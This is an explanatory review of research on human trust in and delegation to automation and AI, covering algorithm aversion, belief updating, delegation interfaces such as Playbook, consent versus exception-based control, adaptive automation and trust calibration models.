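The model takes trust as given, but people may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named one form of this tendency "algorithm aversion". In five experiments, participants saw forecasts by a statistical algorithm, a human, both or neither. They then chose whether the algorithm's or the human's future forecasts would determine their bonus. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

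In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with what appeared to be one AI system on three tasks: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

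Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with those of a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. How far a Bayesian moves depends on how firmly they held the belief to begin with. To measure this, the experimenters asked participants at the start of each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. They converted the replies into a number of imagined past cases, n. After the real case numbered t, a Bayesian's belief changes by:

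(outcome − belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. For example, someone might believe the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen nine cases. If the first answer is wrong, a Bayesian would change that estimate by (0 − 0.6)/(9 + 1), or −0.06, lowering it to 54%. Participants moved in the right direction but on average only about half as far, which would lower the estimate to about 57% in this example.

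People changed their beliefs by about half as much as their own replies implied they should. Part of this shortfall may be an artefact, because errors in measuring n would make people look less responsive than they are. Many replies failed quality checks, for instance because they implied that a right answer would lower someone's belief, so the main analysis used only 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials. Less strict rules for including replies gave similar results, between 47% and 49% of the Bayesian step.

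The two studies can be reconciled because they made different comparisons. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey compared reactions to a machine's mistake with reactions to a human's, while Biswas and colleagues measured reactions to a machine against a mathematical standard. People could underreact to mistakes in general and still react more to a machine's than to a person's. The 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues could not test this because it had no human adviser.

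Biswas and colleagues found that opinions of the AI carry over from one task to another. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher (about 4 in a simpler analysis). The researchers regard this as irrational because someone facing an unrelated task should start afresh, but that standard seems too strict. A person who finds that a system is good at planning a trip has some reason to expect competence elsewhere, especially if they know little else about it. The carry-over is a problem when abilities differ as sharply as they did here. Someone who has seen the AI answer nine out of ten picture questions correctly will tend to expect too much of it on grammar, where it did worse than a coin toss.

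These expectations varied with people's general trust in automation as well as their experience. Before seeing any answers, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust expected the AI to be about 8 percentage points more accurate. Similarly, operators in the plant experiments had different lasting preferences that their latest ratings of the machine didn't capture.

### How people misjudge themselves

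When operators weigh their trust in a system against their confidence in themselves, that self-confidence can be just as inaccurate as the trust. In 2022 Andreas Fügener and colleagues published experiments in which people and an AI system classified images, and either could pass images to the other. The pair did better than the AI alone when the AI delegated to people, even if the people were weak at the task, but people gained nothing from delegating to the AI.

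The participants tried to follow a sensible strategy of keeping the images they felt sure about and passing on the rest, but they could not tell which images they would get right. Fügener and colleagues call this a lack of metaknowledge, meaning knowledge of what one knows. Algorithm aversion did not explain the failure, since the participants seemed to welcome the help.

A made-up example shows how much poor self-assessment can reduce accuracy. Out of 100 images, suppose an AI classifies 80 correctly and a person 70, and the AI is right on 15 of the 30 that the person gets wrong. If the person knows exactly which images they can classify correctly, they keep those 70 and delegate the other 30, and the pair gets 85 right. A second person with the same accuracy follows the same rule and also delegates 30 images, but their feeling of certainty is no better than chance. They get only about 49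 of their 70 right, and the AI gets about 24 of the other 30. The total is about 73, which is worse than letting the AI classify every image.

Patton's ship experiments had similar results. In the second of the three, with 50 people, the aid raised accuracy from 26% to 43%, but how often people used it was unrelated to how well they did without it (r = .007). A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. In the third experiment, people who were more accurate without the aid tended to be more self-confident, but the correlation was only moderate (r = .34). Participants never learned whether a wrong answer was their own fault or the aid's, which would have made it hard to work out how much the aid was helping.

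### How well the difference predicts choices

Trust by itself is a weak predictor of how much people rely on automation. Patton collected 25 correlations between people's trust in automation and how much they used it or followed its advice. The weighted average was about .15, so trust accounted for around 2% of the variance (.15 squared). The individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and the three from Lee and Moray's 1992 study were all negative.

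In Patton's third experiment, trust minus self-confidence predicted use of the aid better than trust alone (correlations of .32 and .12), but only slightly better than self-confidence alone (−.28). Trust minus self-confidence accounted for about 10% of the variance in use, and it had no clear relationship with use when only two ships were on the screen.

The data of Biswas and colleagues better support subtracting self-confidence from trust. When they analysed both judgements together, the odds of delegating were about 21% higher when belief in the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when self-confidence was 10 points higher. They call belief the stronger influence, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two could have equal influence, as the model assumes. Belief in accuracy is narrower than trust, which may be why it predicted choices more clearly.

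Patton's 10% and the 61% to 87% in Lee's thesis measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Lee's equation includes the operator's previous use and personal preference as well as the difference between trust and self-confidence. If people mostly carry on as they were, an equation that contains their last choice will predict the next one well, even if trust adds little. The high figures therefore support the whole equation, but can't show how much that difference contributes. Lee also followed the same operators through a series of faults, which raised and lowered their trust. The difference between trust and self-confidence may predict when one person will switch better than it predicts which of two people will use the machine more.

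Even the 10% may overstate how well the model explains what causes people's choices. Patton asked about trust and self-confidence after people had chosen, to avoid influencing the choice. Someone who had just worked by hand could have reported more self-confidence because of that decision or the practice.

Operators are less likely to delegate when their trust in the automation falls or their self-confidence rises, but the stricter rule that people delegate once trust exceeds self-confidence is less well supported. In the warehouse experiment, average self-confidence was about a point higher than average trust on the ten-point scale, yet more than half of the students chose the aid. A 6 for trust in a machine may not be equivalent to a 6 for self-confidence, so there is no reason to expect people to switch exactly where the two ratings are equal. The ratings alone are a poor basis for predicting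 whether a particular operator will hand over a particular task.

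## Giving instructions and changing the division of work

An operator who hands over a task can also tell the machine how to do it. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) compares the operator to a manager who needs to be in Los Angeles on Monday. The manager can just ask an assistant to arrange the trip, or can also specify the booking site, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. The detailed request takes longer to make, but the result is less likely to surprise the manager.

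Christopher Miller, who designs control systems for unmanned military vehicles, distinguishes five kinds of instruction in *Delegation Architectures*. Applied to a drone that photographs a bridge, they might be:

| Instruction | Example | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a clear picture of the bridge | Achieve it by any available means |
| Plan | Take off, follow the river, photograph the bridge and return | Follow the steps, whatever the outcome |
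| Negative constraint | Do not fly over the village | Avoid it |
| Positive constraint | Pass over the dam on the way | Include it |
| Policy | A sharp picture matters more than saving fuel | Weigh the options by these priorities |

The difference between a goal and a plan matters when conditions change. If fog covers the bridge it was sent to photograph, a drone with only a plan will fly the route and photograph the fog, while a drone with a goal should wait, try another angle, or report that it cannot get the picture.

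### Calling a play

Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed these ideas into a design called Playbook, which they described in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007). The name comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and the players already know what it involves. In Playbook, a task model takes the place of the players' training. The operator's screen and the planning software share this model, which breaks each play into a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks.

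An early prototype planned missions for unmanned combat aircraft, and Miller describes how an operator used it:

1. The operator calls a play, such as "airfield denial", from a menu of three mission types. The task model specifies that this mission includes flying in, attacking and flying out, and may include suppressing air defences.
2. The operator supplies four required details, usually by clicking on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
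3. The operator can edit the play. Opening the task of flying in, for example, gives a choice between flying in formation and flying dispersed. The menus offer only options that are currently feasible, and the operator can continue down to the basic actions that each aircraft can carry out by itself.
4. The operator presses "Finish Plan", and the planner fills in whatever the operator left open.
5. The planner reports back if no plan fits the instructions, for instance because the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel.

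Five selections in the prototype could be enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft, but it handled only plans and positive constraints, and operators could not add new mission types. Miller also wanted a later version to monitor the flight and warn the operator if headwinds or broken equipment made the plan unlikely to succeed.

Deciding how much a machine should report is difficult because an operator who follows everything it does saves no mental effort. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, proposes that how an operator delegates a task should determine what the machine reports. If an operator fixed a drone's altitude but left its route open, the drone would then need to report a change of altitude but not every turn.

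Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off among the operator's workload, the system's unpredictability to the operator, and the competence of the operator and machine together, meaning how often and in how many situations they do the right thing. For a given level of competence, reducing the operator's workload generally makes the system less predictable. An operator who calls a play instead of setting every point on a drone's route has more time for other tasks but knows less about where the drone will go. Playbook lets the operator choose a different balance for each task and change it as the situation changes.

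### The RoboFlag experiments

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version of Playbook in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against the same number of opponents. Depending on the condition, they could call plays, steer the robots by setting points for them to travel to, or do both.

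In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual steering, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands were and whether a command went to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight robots.

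The result with eight robots is a problem for Playbook, because such interfaces are built mainly to let one person supervise many machines. Participants may not have had enough time to choose how to command each robot, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Two years later, a team that included Parasuraman judged that the research had only partly validated the idea, on a relatively simple task. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) called for tests in realistic military scenarios and named workload and the time lost in switching between tasks as possible problems.

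### Approving a plan or stopping it

The operator must also decide whether the machine needs permission to carry out its plan. In management by consent, level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. In management by exception, level 6, it acts unless the operator stops it.

A supervisor can give automation different amounts of authority over different parts of one mission. In Miller's example, the automation needs the supervisor's approval to choose an aircraft and take off, but it can fly to the target without asking. It then only recommends how to photograph the target. Miller argues that the automation must have authority over at least some decisions, because otherwise delegation saves no work.

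Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies* and found that they strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation asks the pilot before acting, most often because it kept the pilot in control. The preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

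Consent gives pilots control only if they notice when a proposal is wrong. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, of one of two kinds that the researchers had defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999):

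- In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. For example, it tells the crew to descend to an altitude above the aircraft.
- In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the instruction in a way that the pilot does not expect or want.

The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were worst at detecting implementation conflicts, above all when the automation did more than they expected.

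Users can easily miss actions that an automated system takes without being asked. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits already stored for the descent, because their designers assumed that a new runway would usually mean landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the crew to meet those limits. Pilots often overlook the deletion because they tend to check that the computer has done what they asked.

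Removing work from the approval process can make people less likely to notice a faulty instruction. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which some pilots had a system that automatically loaded instructions from air traffic control into the flight computer. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice that an instruction to "descend" would make the aircraft climb. When it did climb, some of them intervened late or tried to troubleshoot an autopilot that was working properly.

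Distrusting the automation did not protect pilots either. Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), links poor detection both to high trust in air traffic control and to low trust in the automation. A suspicious pilot still needs to know what the automation is about to do to see that it is wrong. The same is true of anyone who approves a machine's proposals, including a programmer answering a coding agent's prompts.

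Under management by exception, the operator no longer gives these approvals but must decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this decision in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* in the late 1990s, when aviation authorities were considering letting aircraft choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers intervening only when something went wrong. The researchers gave four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher the proposed rules and a simulated incident. Two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after announcing a climb.

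The controllers considered several responses and found a problem with each:

- Taking control of all the incoming aircraft would be "a mad scramble".
- Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would flood the controllers with messages.
- Controlling only the nearest aircraft could push them into the path of others that were still choosing their own routes.
- Warning the pilots would help little, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going.

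The controllers never agreed on a response and eventually left the problem to the pilots. Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. Intervening early is hard to justify and affects many aircraft, but intervening late leaves too little time to resolve the problem. The study had too few participants to show how often controllers would get stuck like this. But the group worked from still pictures of a radar screen with no time limit, so a real incident would probably have been harder.

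An alarm with a fixed threshold does not remove the dilemma, because the designer must still set it to go off early or late. Dekker and Woods prefer a machine that continuously shows how much difficulty it is having. Olson describes an incident that illustrates the need for this. After an engine failed on a China Airlines 747 off San Francisco, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, but the crew could not easily see this. When they disconnected the autopilot, they were unprepared for the force required, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

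### Who should change the division of work

The best division of work may change during a task, for example when a quiet flight becomes a busy approach. In adaptable automation, the operator makes the change, as in Playbook. In adaptive automation, the machine makes it in response to a trigger, which is usually one of four kinds:

- **Events.** The machine takes over a task when something specific happens, such as an engine failure. This is simple, but it ignores whether the particular operator needs help.
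- **Performance.** The machine steps in when the operator makes errors or slows down, by which time the trouble has already started.
- **Physiological measures.** Sensors track the operator's heart, brain activity or eye movements for signs of overload. These signs can be ambiguous, since a racing heart may have other causes.
- **Models.** Software estimates the operator's workload from the tasks in progress or the phase of flight, and the estimate is only as good as the model's assumptions.

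With any of these triggers, the machine may take or return control when the operator does not expect it. A pilot might start correcting the altitude just as the autopilot takes over and makes the same correction. Freedy and colleagues warned that if the machine adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, the unpredictability may outweigh the automation's benefits. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) recommend clear signals of when and why control is shifting, and ample warning before the machine gives it back. This is good advice, but an emergency may leave no time for a warning.

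Adaptable automation avoids these surprises and preserves the operator's authority but, as Vogl and colleagues point out, it gives an overtaxed pilot one more thing to do. Operators may also be too busy to notice that they need help, according to *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023), a review of 14 studies. When operators do change the level of automation, they tend to change it as little as possible, so they learn little about what the system can do.

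Changing the division of work seems to be better than keeping it fixed. Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies compared flexible arrangements with fixed automation or manual work, and reported the benefits as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Flexible arrangements improved task performance by about 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with flexible automation would do better than about 64% of people without it. The benefit was about 0.30 for safety, which included situation awareness and recovery from failures, and about 0.50 for workload.

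These figures cannot show who should make the changes, because Johnson counted both adaptive and adaptable systems as flexible. Two experiments that Saghafian and colleagues review did compare them directly:

| Measure | Sauer and others (2013) | Park and others (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Adaptive better | Adaptive better |
| Workload | Adaptable better | Adaptive better |
| Situation awareness | Adaptable better | Not compared in the review |
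| Trust | Adaptable better | Not compared in the review |

The findings on workload may conflict because the researchers measured it differently. Sauer's team relied on people's own ratings, while Park's also used objective measures. People may feel less burdened when they are in charge, even if they are doing more. A third study in the review, by Chen and others, found that neither arrangement could maximise performance while maintaining situation awareness. The evidence therefore tentatively favours adaptive automation for performance and adaptable automation for awareness and trust.

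The trigger for a change may matter as much as who decides on it. In Johnson's analysis, triggers based on the operator's state gave the largest benefits, followed by those based on events. Triggers based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent benefits. Some experiments found that performance triggers increased fatigue and anxiety, and Johnson suggests that operators worry that the machine will take over as soon as they falter. Some newer systems therefore switch only when performance drops and workload also appears high.

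### When there is no time to ask

Some emergencies end before a person can approve or veto the machine's action. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, argues that the machine should sometimes take control without being told to. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), he finds fixed rules about "who does what" inadequate and considers how people and machines can share control or trade it back and forth.

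One of Inagaki's main examples is an engine failure during take-off. The pilot must either stop or continue, and above a certain speed there is too little runway left to stop. A pilot who hesitates may brake too late, but a machine that always brakes at once will respond to false alarms. Inagaki concluded from a probability analysis that authority to decide should depend on the situation rather than always belong to the pilot or always to the machine.

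A simplified calculation shows when a machine should respond to a possible danger without waiting for a person. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, D the extra harm from waiting if it is, and F the harm from an unnecessary intervention that a person would have prevented. The machine should act by itself when pD is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is above F/(D + F).

Suppose a car's sensors detect an obstacle. An unnecessary stop would do 1 unit of harm. If the car is so close that waiting for the driver would add 50 units of harm in a real emergency, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real emergency is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the obstacle is far enough away that waiting would add only 0.25 units, the threshold is 1/1.25, or 80%. At a probability of 50%, the car should therefore brake by itself in the first case and warn the driver in the second.

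In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (2011), Inagaki argued for letting assistance systems in cars correct or prevent some driver errors, since a driver who has misread the situation may not respond correctly to it. Inagaki and Sheridan argued in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (2012) that whether the human must have final authority depends on the context.

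This conflicts with Billings's principle that the operator must be in command. Olson reports that giving operators responsibility without matching authority has led to poor results in a range of fields. Olson adds that designers cannot foresee every situation in which a pilot might have good reason to override the machine. The calculation above has the same weakness, because someone must estimate p, D and F in advance.

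Inagaki's argument is therefore strongest for well-understood dangers that develop faster than a person can react, such as an imminent collision. It is weaker when the danger is unfamiliar or there is time to ask the operator. Operators can keep some command over automatic interventions by authorising them beforehand. A driver who knows what emergency braking does and leaves it switched on has, in effect, given the car a standing instruction. The pilots of the 737 MAX could not authorise one of its automatic systems in this way because their manual did not describe it.

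## How trust forms and how well it matches the system

A driver who leaves emergency braking switched on trusts the car to brake when it should, and only then. Many of these drivers have never felt the system brake, so their trust must come partly from something other than experience, and it may not match how well the system works. Lee and See, whose definition of trust most researchers have adopted, also proposed a model of how trust forms and leads to reliance.

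### From information to reliance

The model is a loop. For a driver with a new cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, it might run as follows:

1. **Information.** The driver reads the manual, hears a colleague praise the system and watches it follow a lorry.
2. **Belief.** She concludes that it keeps a safe distance on motorways.
3. **Trust.** She feels comfortable letting it control her speed.
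4. **Intention.** She decides to use it on the way home, after also considering how tired she is, how risky the road looks and how well she drives herself.
5. **Reliance.** She switches it on, unless the traffic leaves her no time to do so.
6. **New information.** She sees how it brakes when another car cuts in, and revises her beliefs.

Lee and See took the sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour. Separating trust from reliance allows for cases such as the lost driver who follows a navigation system despite having little trust in it.

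A small difference in initial trust can grow through the same feedback loop that can perpetuate a poor choice between manual and automatic control. One driver tries the system, sees it work and trusts it more, while another who was slightly more doubtful never tries it and so doesn't learn that it works. The effect should be weaker for automation that people can watch without relying on it, such as a system that highlights hazards.

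### What trust is based on

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust:

- **Performance** is what the system does, including its past reliability. The cruise control has worked for a month without trouble.
- **Process** is how it works. The driver knows that it measures distance by radar, which works in the dark.
- **Purpose** is why it exists. Its makers intended it for motorways, not for city streets.

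People also infer one basis of trust from another. A driver who knows that the system uses radar can expect it to perform well at night before trying it. Trust with several bases should be more stable than trust with only one, since a single bad experience contradicts only part of what the person knows. But Lee and See draw this idea from research on relationships between people, where purpose means the other person's motives. A machine has no motives, so its purpose has to be its designers' purpose.

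The same information can affect trust by three routes. On the analytic route, people reason from evidence, for example by estimating how often the system will fail and how serious a failure would be. On the analogical route, they trust the system as they trust others in the same category, or they go by its reputation. On the affective route, they respond emotionally when the system meets or violates their expectations.

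Rumour and appearance can affect trust, as well as direct evidence. False alarms usually make people respond more slowly to warnings, but in a 1995 experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the delay. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so.

Lee and See consider the affective route the most powerful. Much of their evidence is indirect. In gambling experiments, for example, people with damage to part of the frontal lobe could reason normally but made poor choices because they lacked the usual emotional reactions. The evidence that hearsay and surface features change trust is more direct than the evidence that emotion outweighs reasoning when people deal with machines.

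### Does trust develop in a fixed order?

In 1985 the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust in close relationships develops from predictability to dependability and then to faith. Partners would first learn what to expect of each other, then come to see each other as dependable, and finally develop faith that the other will care for them in situations they have not yet faced. Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. An operator would first learn that the machine acts consistently, then come to count on it as a whole, and finally develop faith that it will cope with situations the operator has not yet seen it handle.

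Muir and Moray tested this in 1996 with a simulated pasteurisation plant and questionnaires after each session. They found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of its performance, so at first they could rely only on faith.

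*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found neither order. Dependability predicted trust best throughout. The undergraduates also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the operators in 1996, so people may now approach such a plant with different expectations.

The lead author's thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020), reports two experiments with the plant and one with a partly automated car. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust in these as well. However, the first experiment had only 12 participants, all male students. In a group that small, chance can easily change which of the three predictors is best, especially if people who find a machine dependable also tend to find it predictable. The failed replication gives good reason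 to doubt that early trust always rests on faith, but it is weaker evidence that dependability always comes first.

Some differences in trust exist before a person has used the machine at all. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed studies published between 2002 and 2013 and divided trust into three layers:

- **Dispositional trust** is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with age, culture and personality.
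- **Situational trust** depends on the circumstances, such as workload, risk, mood and self-confidence.
- **Learned trust** comes from knowledge of the system. Part of it exists beforehand, from reputation or similar machines, and the rest comes from use.

People who tend to trust automation may still be good at noticing its failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that measured people's complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on the complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but say the idea needs more research.

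### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use four terms to describe how well trust matches a system:

- **Calibration** is how closely the level of trust matches what the system can do.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between different levels of capability.
- **Functional specificity** is how far a person trusts each part or mode of a system separately.
- **Temporal specificity** is how closely trust follows changes in capability, whether over time or from one situation to another.

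Suppose a car reads speed-limit signs for its driver. To put trust and capability on the same scale, we can measure the driver's trust as the percentage of signs she expects the car to read correctly.

| Condition | Car's accuracy | Driver's trust | Error in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 95% | 82% | 13 points too low |
| Rain | 80% | 80% | None |
| Snow at night | 60% | 78% | 18 points too high |

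Averaged over the three conditions, she expects 80% accuracy and the car achieves about 78%, so her trust looks well calibrated. But its resolution is poor, because her trust varies by only 4 points while the car's accuracy varies by 35. Its temporal specificity is also poor, because her trust hardly changes with the weather.

Suppose she would read 75% of the signs correctly herself in any weather, and follows whichever reading she expects to be more accurate, the car's or her own. She will then follow the car in all three conditions, including snow, where she would be more accurate than the car.

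Evidence on functional specificity is mixed. In the pasteurisation plant, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers on matching trust to a system's abilities. They describe a contrary result, in which one inaccurate system made people trust similar, independent systems less and check them more. The plant operators could switch each pump to manual separately, so they may have judged each one by its own performance.

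### Measuring the match

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, sometimes with a single question. Some infer it from behaviour, and a few have used brain activity or eye movements. A questionnaire score alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated to the system, because the same score may be too high for one system and too low for another.

In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 711 people about police use of facial recognition and 227 about its use for payments. They matched scores on a trust questionnaire to descriptions such as "I mostly trust it", and suggested that moderate to high trust is generally desirable, while complete trust may be a warning sign. They are right that the highest score should not be the goal. But as they acknowledge, the scores need interpreting in context. For example, someone who mostly trusts a system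 that usually fails trusts it too much.

Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways of comparing trust with capability. The most common is to check whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. The driver in the example would pass this test, because she trusts the car slightly more in daylight than in snow.

Some researchers instead calculate the correlation between trust and capability. The driver would do even better on this measure, scoring .997, because her trust falls almost perfectly in line with the car's accuracy. A correlation does not reflect how small the changes in trust are, or whether trust is too high or too low overall.

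In 18 of the 96 papers, researchers compared what people did with what they ideally should have done. In one experiment, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for both speed and accuracy. From the aid's reliability, the researchers could calculate how many images people should leave to it. Leaving 18 was too many, and leaving 10 was too few. The same method would show that the driver should stop following the car in snow.

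Behaviour can be a poor guide to trust, though, because people also rely on machines for other reasons. In the model that Jeevanandam and Jain fitted to individual drivers, crossing any one of three thresholds (θ) is enough for a driver to use the automation:

trust > θ₁, or perceived risk < θ₂, or workload > θ₃

A driver with too much to do may use a system that they do not trust. In a simulator study, trust, perceived risk or both explained most drivers' choices. Workload mattered for only one driver, perhaps because the participants had no other task.

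People's stated views of automation can also contradict how they use it. Lee and See mention a 2002 study in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which users saw a more human-like system as more benevolent but relied on it to the same extent, so measuring only their behaviour would have missed the change in trust.

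### A model of trust after each success and failure

Trust also changes during use, which a questionnaire at the end of an experiment will miss. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that predicts a person's trust after every success or failure. It represents trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. These act as running totals of good and bad experience, and the predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

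trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, wₛ, to α, and each failure adds another fixed amount, w_f, to β. Each person has their own starting values of α and β and their own two weights.

Suppose that α starts at 60 and β at 40, so that trust, α/(α + β), is 60%. In an illustration by Guo and Yang, a success adds 20 to α and a failure adds 50 to β. With these weights, a success on the first task raises trust to 80/120, or 67%, while a failure lowers it to 60/150, or 40%. The failure therefore lowers trust about three times as much as the success raises it.

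Each success or failure changes trust less as experience accumulates. After 80 successes and 20 failures, α is 1,660, β is 1,040 and trust is 61%. Another failure lowers trust by only about 1 percentage point, because it adds 50 to a total of 2,700 rather than 100.

If the machine's reliability, r, stays constant, trust eventually settles at:

r × wₛ / [r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f]

When the two weights are equal, this simplifies to r, so a person expects 80% success from a machine that succeeds 80% of the time, which is perfect calibration. With weights of 20 and 50, the person's trust in the same machine ends up at 62%. If the driver kept a separate tally for each condition, these weights would put her trust in the sign reader at 88% in daylight, 62% in rain and 38% in snow. Her trust would be too low in all three conditions, but it would distinguish them well.

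Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials, steering four simulated drones while a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable reported possible threats. The participants rated their trust after every trial. The model used each person's first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that and data from the other participants to predict that person's remaining ratings.

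Guo and Yang's model predicted people's trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for another model called Optimo. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Guo and Yang had altered the other two to use only the machine's performance and not what the operator did. Predictions were worse when people reported their trust less often, with an error of 0.085 when they reported it every 25 trials.

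Not everyone behaved as the model predicted. Guo and Yang sorted people into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust settled as predicted, "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a later study that fitted the same kind of model to each participant's data from 100 trials and also identified three types.

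The model treats every outcome as a clear success or failure that the operator learns about at once. It also assumes that the machine's ability never changes, which is a serious limit in practice. In the example above, a machine that broke down completely after 100 trials would have to fail 13 times in a row before trust fell below 50%. Most people would surely notice the change sooner and could then disregard the old record, but the model keeps adding to it. The model also predicts only ratings of trust, not whether the operator will use the machine.

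### What improves calibration

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They recommend showing operators how the system has performed in the past, how it works and which situations it handles badly. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better, if operators can judge when to rely on it but cannot do so with a more capable one.

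In an experiment with simulated cars by Wischnewski and colleagues, telling people what an automated vehicle could and could not do increased their trust in both more and less capable vehicles, and reduced accidents with the less capable ones. Trust and safety may have increased together because people knew when to be careful.

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany studied how such information affects trust when something goes wrong. In their simulator experiment, published in 2019, 47 people supervised an automated car while playing a game on a tablet. Before the main drive, about half of them learned that reflections, for example from the white side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and make it pull over, and they experienced such a stop during practice. The others learned only that the car would go into a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

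The warning did not noticeably reduce initial trust, which averaged 5.19 on a seven-point scale with the detailed information and 5.33 without it. Some people in each group then experienced a malfunction during the drive. Trust among those without the detailed information dropped from 5.60 to 5.13 and recovered to 5.55 after the next stretch of normal driving. Among those with it, trust dropped from 5.75 to 5.67 and then rose to 5.83.

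The result is encouraging, but these two groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested for a drop in trust in each group separately. A significant drop in only one group does not establish that the groups differed. The experiment measured how steady trust was, not whether it was accurate, and trust should fall if a malfunction reveals a real weakness that the driver did not know about.

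Displays that show a system's confidence or reliability during use have had mixed results. Wischnewski and colleagues found that continually updated reliability information improved calibration more than a fixed figure did. But such displays increased workload in some experiments, and unreliable ones led people to trust the system too much. Cues that appear only when people rely on the system too much or too little may help. In an experiment on detecting potholes, people who got such cues did better than people who saw the system's performance all the time. Designers can use this approach only where the system can estimate its likely performance and detect whether the person is relying on it.

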